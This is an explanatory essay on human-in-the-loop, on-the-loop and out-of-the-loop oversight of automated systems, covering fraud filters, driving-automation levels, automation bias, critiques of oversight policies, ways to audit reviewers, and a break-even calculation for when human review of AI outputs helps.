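# AI systems that act without human intervention: when removing the human is justified and when no one is left accountable

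## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

Engineers, militaries and lawyers use "the loop" to mean the repeated cycle in which an automated system takes in information, decides on a response and carries it out. The human is "in" the loop when the system waits for a person to approve each response, and "on" the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches. In many systems the human is "out of" the loop, meaning that the system acts with nobody watching.

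Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a human operator must prevent accidents; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise an attack; and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. As a result, people use it loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists apply the phrase both to a worker who labels examples for a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

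### One fraud filter, run three ways

When a customer pays by card, a bank's fraud filter estimates the chance that the payment is fraudulent. FICO's *How Fast Is Card Fraud Detected?* reports that its Falcon software does this in 40 to 60 milliseconds, using details such as the amount, merchant, place, time of day and account history. A high score may lead the bank to block the card. Some blocks hit honest customers, and Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* attributes this largely to rigid rules that lack context.

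Suppose first that the filter only lists suspect cards, and that every card keeps working until a clerk reviews the case and presses a button. The clerk is in the loop because the system cannot act on any decision until a person makes or approves it.

The bank could instead let the filter block cards itself, while the clerk watches the blocks appear on a screen and lifts any that look mistaken. The clerk is then on the loop, which means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does.

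The bank could also do without the clerk. The filter then blocks the card without anyone checking first, and the customer finds out at the till. The human is out of the loop because the system decides and acts with no person able or expected to intervene before the action takes effect. Visa describes filters that can block a payment automatically, often within milliseconds, and can also verify or escalate it.

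The software and the scores may be identical in all three versions, but a simple test is what happens when the clerk goes to lunch. Blocking stops if the clerk is in the loop and continues, mistakes included, if the clerk is on the loop. Baum and Laux build their definitions on this difference. They call a person in the loop "constitutive", meaning that the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is "corrective", meaning that the process runs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override the result. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

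Being in or on the loop does not guarantee that a person does anything useful. A clerk who presses "approve" on every case within a second is still in the loop, because no block happens without the click, but adds no judgement. EDPS (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the system's decisions rather than being a procedural formality. Baum and Laux argue that an alert person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. That is plausible, but it depends on how well people monitor machines that usually work.

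### Which decision, and over what time

A person may take part in some of a system's functions and not in others. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The fraud filter gathers and analyses information by itself in all three versions above. When people say that the clerk is in the loop, they mean that the clerk takes part in the decision to block.

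A person can be in, on and out of the loop of the same machine, depending on the function. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The driver is out of the loop for emergency braking, which happens too fast to correct, but may be able to adjust the braking system's sensitivity beforehand.

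Whether a human can be on the loop also depends on how long the system's action lasts. Suppose the filter both refuses the suspect payment and blocks the card. The refusal is over in a fraction of a second, too fast for any clerk to step in, even one who watches the screen all day. But the block may last for hours, so the same clerk has time to lift it.

People can also intervene after the filter has acted. A customer may phone to complain, and an employee may then override the filter's decision with a different one. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that data protection law can give people a right to this kind of intervention after an automated decision. An auditor may also read a month of logs and conclude that the filter blocks too many cards. Baum and Laux count such an auditor as an "asynchronous" human on the loop, because the auditor can correct the process.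 But the auditor is too late to stop last month's blocks. The human was out of the loop for each of those individual blocks, even if an appeal or audit followed.

### Levels of automation

Researchers have long tried to turn these distinctions into a scale. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale's ten levels in 2000, roughly as follows.

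| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
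| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop if the person can still reverse the action, otherwise out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The right-hand column is not part of the original scale, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. Baum and Laux object that such a ranking hides a break between levels 5 and 6. The move is only one of nine steps on the scale, but it reverses the default. If the person does not answer, nothing happens at level 5, whereas the machine goes ahead at level 6.

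Carmakers and regulators use a different scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale sorts driving features by who performs each part of the driving task and who takes over when something goes wrong.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure |
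|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Shared: the system handles one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in set conditions | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Level 2 features, which are common, put the driver on the loop. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, names General Motors' SuperCruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which both require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times.

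Unlike at level 2, the person in a level 3 car may stop supervising, but must respond to the system's requests for help. A level 4 system handles problems without that help. If a part fails, or if the car is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for, the system brings the car to a safe state, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. The person inside is a passenger and may be asleep. If the passenger asks to take the wheel, a level 4 car may delay the handover, for example in the middle of a tight curve. IIHS reports that level 3 vehicles are very rare and that level 5 vehicles do not yet exist.

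A machine can reach a high level without being clever if almost nothing unexpected can get in its way. SAE International gives the example of airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have run at level 4 for decades. The levels also record what the manufacturer intended, regardless of what people do. SAE International still classes a person who falls asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car as the user who is ready to take over. A person can therefore be assigned a job under the levels without doing it, as can a person who is given an approval button.

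### Where familiar systems fall

Humans are out of the loop in recommendation engines, which choose the videos, products or posts that a website shows each visitor. Nobody approves the individual items, and a service that assembles a different page for every visitor could hardly work if someone had to. GroupLens, a 1994 system for the Usenet discussion network, already used other readers' ratings to predict how each reader would rate each article, with no editor in between. Public argument about removing humans tends to concern newer machines, but this very common kind of automated decision never had a person approving each item.

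Credit scoring is harder to classify. The scoring company's software analyses the applicant, and a loan officer at the bank may make the decision, which puts the officer in the loop. But if the officer simply follows the score, the score is in effect the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision.

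An aircraft autopilot holds the heading and altitude the pilot has selected, moving the control surfaces without needing approval for each movement. The pilot is on the loop because they watch the instruments and can disconnect the autopilot. Waymo's robotaxis, which IIHS lists as level 4, have no driver watching them. Staff may give a driverless vehicle remote assistance, which means advice or confirmation while the vehicle continues to drive itself. SAE International would class a vehicle as level 3 if it relied on a remote person to take over after a failure.

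Missile defence systems fall at different points on the scale, and some are hard to place. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop types, and the Pentagon uses similar categories. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to an incoming rocket, and an operator must decide at once whether to fire, so the operator is in the loop, if only for an instant. With the American C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, the military writer P. W. Singer found that the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon with such limited supervision as out of the loop. This seems right for C-RAM, because an operator can react to a signal in half a second but can hardly judge whether the machine has picked the right target.

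The human's place in the loop is not fixed for AI agents, which use tools and accounts to carry out tasks of many steps without being told each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five roles for the user. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An approver is in the loop for the risky steps and at most on the loop for everything else, so the approver's control depends heavily on which steps count as risky.

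### Three things that "human control" can mean

SAE International avoids the word "control" when describing the roles of driver and machine, because engineers, lawyers and the public each mean something different by it. In arguments about automation, "human control" can refer to at least three powers: approving each action, stopping the system, and setting its goals and limits.

Approving a system's individual actions and setting the rules it follows are separate forms of control, and a person may have one without the other. A bank clerk who approves every card block may have no say over the score at which the fraud filter flags a card. A bank that blocks cards without a clerk's approval still sets that score, and so chooses how many honest customers have their cards blocked for each thief it stops. A robotaxi passenger can ask the car to pull over but approves none of its turns, and the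 operating company decides which streets it may use. Singer observed that humans take part in C-RAM's decisions mainly through the initial programming.

Researchers disagree about how far limits set in advance can replace supervision while a system runs. Baum and Laux call such limits "anticipatory" control, provided that people can inspect the results and revise the limits, and they suggest that it may remain workable for agents too fast and too opaque for anyone to correct in the moment. Mitchell and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that because agents are designed for flexible use, no one can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, and they conclude that someone has to assess its conduct while it runs. The disagreement is about how well people can foresee what a system will encounter. A bank can set sensible limits on everything a fraud filter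 might do because the filter has few possible actions, but an agent with access to someone's email and bank account has many more.

Who answers for harm is a separate question from who had control, and it involves three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for an outcome. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it, and it can exist without moral fault. If a bank's fraud filter leaves a traveller abroad without money, a regulator might require the bank to explain how it set the filter, and a court might order it to compensate the traveller, even if no one at the bank was morally to blame.

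## Why people who supervise machines miss their errors

Psychologists have argued for decades that people are badly suited to supervising machines that usually work, and that the job can get harder as the machine gets better. If a clerk was watching the fraud filter when it blocked the traveller's card and did not lift the block, the reason may be this difficulty rather than carelessness, though the clerk may also have been careless.

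### How supervision decays

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known account of the problem, drawing mostly on process industries such as chemical plants. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what we would expect. Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also install a control system because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job well.

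People who supervise machines miss errors partly because errors are rare. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a display where very little happened for only about half an hour before their attention failed. Making operators log the readings may not help, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to catch unlikely faults, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its test driver was reportedly watching a television show.

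People who only watch also lose track of what the machine is doing. An operator who runs a process by hand keeps a mental picture of its current state and what it will probably do next. Building that picture takes time, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied how people coped when a navigation task was automated with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, and the system failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the poorer grasp was the shift from actively working on the task to passively receiving information about it. Their phrase "out of the loop" describes a state of mind, so it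 can apply to a person who is formally on the loop, with a screen to watch and a button to press.

Operators who stop running a process by hand gradually lose their skill. According to Bainbridge, a practised operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while one out of practice overcorrects and can make the process oscillate. Operators also lose knowledge, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She worried that supervisors who had once done the job by hand were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. Doctors may face the same problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study across several medical centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which examined whether endoscopists lose skill after working with AI.

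All this matters most when the machine fails and the person has to take over. The automatic controls may have hidden a fault by compensating for it until it was beyond control. The operator, out of practice, then has to act quickly on very little information in a situation that is probably unusual. Bainbridge pointed out that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

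Some of Bainbridge's argument applies even to an alert and skilled supervisor. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no one can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job "an impossible task". The job is easier when the supervisor has information that the machine lacks. A bank clerk who cannot recalculate a fraud score can still phone the customer and ask whether they made the payment.

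Bainbridge was mainly describing people who monitor a continuous process. A radiologist or loan officer who reviews one case at a time doesn't need to keep track of a plant's changing state, and must act on every case. Such reviewers still miss errors, often while looking directly at them.

### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A fraud clerk makes an error of commission by upholding a mistaken block, and an error of omission by overlooking a theft because the filter gave it a low score.

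Complacency is a failure to watch closely because the person assumes that all is well. A complacent clerk does not open the case, while a clerk with automation bias may open it, see from the customer's history that the payment looks normal, and still decide that the filter must be right. The two often occur together, particularly in errors of omission, but they need different remedies. An alarm may prompt a complacent clerk to check the case, but it will not give a clerk who defers to the filter the confidence to disagree with it.

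It can also be sensible to accept a machine's output unchecked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer checking a draft with financial figures for three companies. A full check takes nine lookups of three minutes each, or 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Assuming a full check would catch any error, it is worth doing when the chance of an error in the draft is above 27/600, or 4.5%. More generally, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is the loss if it gets through and *c* is the time or money spent checking. Below that threshold, a reviewer can reasonably trust the draft without checking it, although some errors will get through.

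Welfare office staff who skip checking a machine's decisions may be behaving reasonably from the office's point of view but very badly from the claimant's. If the office wrongly refuses a claim, it may lose little, while the claimant loses the rent money.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* calls this "disuse" and notes that false alarms often cause it. Researchers testing for automation bias therefore have to see what people do when a machine is wrong, not just count how often they agree with it.

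### What people do when the advice is wrong

In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

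Some of this may be deference to advice in general. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of its label.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect among pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then did so again with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold after starting on the other side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. The 38 are about 7% of all assisted assessments, but the AI was right in some of the 560, so the pathologists must have given way more often than that when it was wrong. The samples were too small for formal tests, and a gap of nine cases is weak evidence that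 the advice did more harm than good. Time pressure did not make the pathologists give way more often, but their estimates were further off when they did.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants identified something themselves, then saw an AI's recommendation. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9% or lower in both groups. The pathology study also let people make up their own minds first, which may be part of the reason both studies found less automation bias than the mammogram study.

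The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Many offices add this extra work by letting staff agree with one click but requiring a written reason for disagreeing.

These experiments have clear right answers, whereas human oversight is often meant to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI that was either fair or biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the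 unfair AI as the fair one. An earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), reports that they largely ignored the advice. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, because the later one also credits the fair AI with reducing gender bias, which it could not have done if everyone had ignored it. But in neither account did the professionals identify and reject the discriminatory advice, as reviewers are meant to do.

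Short experiments may understate the problem, because someone who has spent a year approving good recommendations may miss more errors than a volunteer who has seen 40. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors.

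### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks results like these undermine a whole approach to regulation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that governments allow an algorithm on condition that a person supervises it, but this protects the public only if the person can find and correct the algorithm's mistakes. He says the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably, and that some of their overrides make decisions worse. He concludes that requiring supervision leaves the mistakes in place, makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and lets the agency and its supplier avoid answering for the harm.

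The claim that the policies assume reviewers can catch errors is convincing, since they require a human reviewer without requiring evidence that the reviewer does catch them. Some later rules are more realistic. The EU's AI Act, for instance, explicitly mentions automation bias.

It is less clear whether people lack the ability to catch these errors. The very experienced radiologists still rated 45.5% of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The evidence shows that people often fail under ordinary working conditions, not that they must. Green's argument does not depend on the stronger claim, because the public has no reason to feel reassured if agencies do not check whether their own reviewers are among those who succeed.

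Two cases illustrate the reassurance that worries Green. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to send out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. We can't tell from either case how often a government would have rejected a bad system if no one had promised a human reviewer, so the size of this effect is still a guess.

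Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because companies and commentators use it to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. Organisations can also have a legal incentive to claim that a human is involved, since some European data protection rights apply only to solely automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. Their criticism does not apply to every use of the phrase, but it does apply when an organisation cannot answer those questions.

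Green wants "institutional" oversight, in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public then gets a say before the agency goes ahead. His proposal does not simply remove the reviewer, so it allows for the obvious objection that a flawed algorithm may still be better with a weak reviewer than with none.

### What a supervisor needs

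Many researchers reply to Green that organisations have set supervisors up to fail, and could do better. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) explains. A supervisor needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, command of their own actions (which a drunk or exhausted person lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. The EDPS adopts a similar list. Gaube and colleagues break the job into smaller steps, in a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The relevant information must exist, and the supervisor must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act. An action that would help must also still be available.

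In practice, people who supervise machines often lack the authority to overrule them. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were officially allowed to override the algorithm, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It also reports that advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to intervene.

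Supervisors also need enough time. Faas and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. Organisations that buy a system to save time are under pressure to keep review short, and Green makes the same point about overseers with tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). People who approve an AI agent's steps may also tire of constant requests.

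Explaining a recommendation does not always help the person reviewing it. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, described by EDPS, wrong recommendations for antidepressants led to worse choices when they came with simple explanations. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation that sounds sensible but gives the reviewer nothing to check may do harm.

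Competence includes knowing how the machine fails. The EDPS recommends showing supervisors real failures during training, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She warned that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies.

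What the organisation rewards also affects whether reviewers report errors. Robodebt's staff had targets for the number of notices they processed. In the hiring and lending experiment, according to EDPS, employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better screens will not fix this, because a reviewer may see the problem and have good reasons to keep quiet.

### Can better design raise detection?

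The best-supported change is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage it. It also leaves a record of the person's initial judgement. But it takes longer, since the person does the whole task, and it cannot work in an emergency. It also doesn't fully prevent over-reliance, since the pathologists who abandoned 38 correct judgements had made their own estimates first.

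In airport-style X-ray screening, software adds fictional weapons or other threats to images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. EDPS describes this as a way to maintain attention, but gives no figure for how much detection improves. The method has limits when people are supervising a machine. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, and cited a study in which people who made every decision themselves did worse with a computer's help, because checking it added to their work. Screeners are looking for weapons, so a planted one gives them no reason to distrust their equipment. But a bank clerk who checks a fraud filter and keeps finding planted mistakes may conclude that the filter is useless, unless the bank explains afterwards which mistakes were tests.

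Designers can also leave people more of the work. Endsley and Kiris found that operators' loss of awareness depended strongly on their level of control, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels of automation, partly as a way to keep operators involved. Alternatively, an organisation can add a second reviewer. The EDPS recommends that the two reviewers judge separately when one's initial opinion might sway the other. But Gaube and colleagues, applying their framework to hiring, found that two overseers might each leave the job to the other.

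All these measures treat the human as a weak component that needs support. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, also argues that many safety measures depend on people's ability to adapt. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not show whether a particular reviewer is catching errors. Green expects a limit to what better design can achieve. The evidence so far supports trying these changes and measuring the results, but it is too thin to justify assuming that they work.

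### Signs an auditor could measure

An auditor can start with the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers might have been approving recommendations without checking them, or they might have been checking carefully and found the system right 95% of the time. To interpret the override rate, the auditor also needs an estimate of how often the system is wrong.

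Human review can be useless even when the override rate looks plausible. Suppose a fraud filter blocks 1,000 cards and 100 of the blocks are mistakes. A perfect clerk lifts those 100 blocks, an override rate of 10%. A clerk who lifts 100 blocks at random has the same rate, but corrects only about 10 of the mistakes and unblocks about 90 cards that were being used for fraud. An override rate of zero over thousands of cases is stronger evidence of useless review, provided the auditor knows that some of the filter's decisions were wrong.

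Time per case can show more directly that a review is a formality. If a file takes four minutes to read and the reviewer approves it in ten seconds, the reviewer has not read it. A long time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may be doing something else while the file is open. Recording which documents the reviewer opens works better. *Counting the Bandages* tracked lookups by an AI reviewer as it checked drafts containing planted errors. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The pattern may differ for people, but an employer could plot its own reviewers' catch rate against their lookups.

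The most direct test of reviewers is to plant errors, because the auditor then knows the right answers. The auditor mixes wrong outputs into the normal workload, makes sure none can affect a real person, and counts how many the reviewer corrects. The auditor also counts how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The sample has to be reasonably large. If a clerk catches 20 of 25 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, so a good score on the last day of training is not enough.

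## When a human reviewer makes decisions better or worse

An auditor can use the two rates measured by planting errors, along with the machine's error rate, to work out whether review reduces errors or adds to them.

### A simple test

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *f* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, some of the machine's errors survive and the reviewer adds new ones:

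errors with review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review therefore helps only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer corrects 30% of wrong outputs and spoils 1% of right ones.

| Machine's error rate | Machine errors that survive | Errors the reviewer adds | Total with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.98% | 2.38% |
| 3.2% | 2.26% | 0.97% | 3.2% |
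| 10% | 7% | 0.9% | 7.9% |

The break-even error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of right outputs the reviewer spoils. Here it is about 3.2%, so the same reviewer, with the same effort, improves the results of a machine that errs 10% of the time and worsens those of one that errs 2% of the time. At 2%, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, and the reviewer spoils more outputs than they correct, even if they spoil only a small share of the right ones. Doubling *d* or halving *f* would roughly halve the break-even rate. The calculation may overstate the benefit of reviewing very accurate machines, because it holds *d* constant, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

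Errors also differ in cost. If *L* is the loss from a machine error that gets through, *S* the loss from a spoiled output and *c* the cost of one review, review is worthwhile when

*e* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *S* + *c*

In 10,000 outputs, the machine that errs 2% of the time makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 60 of them and spoils 98 right outputs. If each review costs $2 and each spoiled output costs $50, the total cost of review is $24,900, or $415 for each error corrected. That is a waste of money if a machine error costs $200, but if one costs $10,000, the corrections save $600,000, even though the reviewer makes more errors than they correct.

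Human review is therefore justified when an AI's errors are severe enough, provided that the reviewer's own mistakes are milder. In medical screening they may not be, because a doctor who overrules a referral can cause the missed diagnosis that the review was meant to prevent. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at a Spanish hospital where general practitioners check retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes. From July 2020, the doctors saw an AI's recommendation before deciding whether to refer each patient. They followed 49% of its recommendations to refer, and the doctor with the most cases followed 23%. An ophthalmologist later reviewed 328 of the rejected referrals without knowing the earlier decisions, and judged that 306 of the patients should have been referred.

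The sample came from cases that the doctors had graded as mild disease, so it doesn't show their overall error rate. The doctors also referred 180 patients whom the AI would not have referred, and specialists confirmed moderate disease in only two. Pinto and colleagues, who built the tool, conclude that it could safely do the first stage of screening alone. That would cut human readings of photograph sets from 26,318 to 6,125, but the share of patients sent to an ophthalmologist would rise from about 15% to 27%. Nobody knows how much disease the doctors and the AI both missed, because patients whom neither flagged for referral did not normally see a specialist.

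### People, machines and the two together

Few experiments measure *d* and *f* directly, but many compare a person alone, a machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Measured by Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

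Combining people with a machine produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the machine (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the machine alone when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54). Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks where people chose between set options, while tasks that involved creating something showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

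In two experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Since *e* was 27% in both tasks, the difference must come from *d* and *f*. By the formula, the bird classifiers corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, while the hotel reviewers spoiled at least 5% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

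AI has become the stronger partner in many more tasks since these experiments. Recent medical studies mostly show the same pattern of losses. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors worked on written cases. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), doctors working on rare diseases improved substantially with a model's help but still did worse than the model alone.

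*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) randomised 101 American generalist physicians to answer questions drawn from real requests to specialists, with and without AI. The AI helped, but the assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone, and they often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had included everything it recommended, their answers would have been better than both the ones they gave and the AI's own. The doctors knew useful things that the AI did not, so a better way of combining the two might outperform either alone.

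The scores probably exaggerate the gap, because Wu and colleagues counted advice that a doctor did not write down as an omission, and busy doctors may not list every follow-up step. Depending on the model, the AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by leaving something out, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

Doctors are sometimes right to disagree with an AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Those who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed were more often right than wrong, though this varied between doctors.

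Evidence from ordinary hospital work is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists reading over 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when to trust the AI or just started deferring to it. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably mistaken, but treatment may have dissolved some clots by then. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

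The formula works for any reviewer, including an AI model. Wu and colleagues also had AI models check each other's recommendations. Teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, probably because the teammates shared fewer errors. But some teams did worse than a single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

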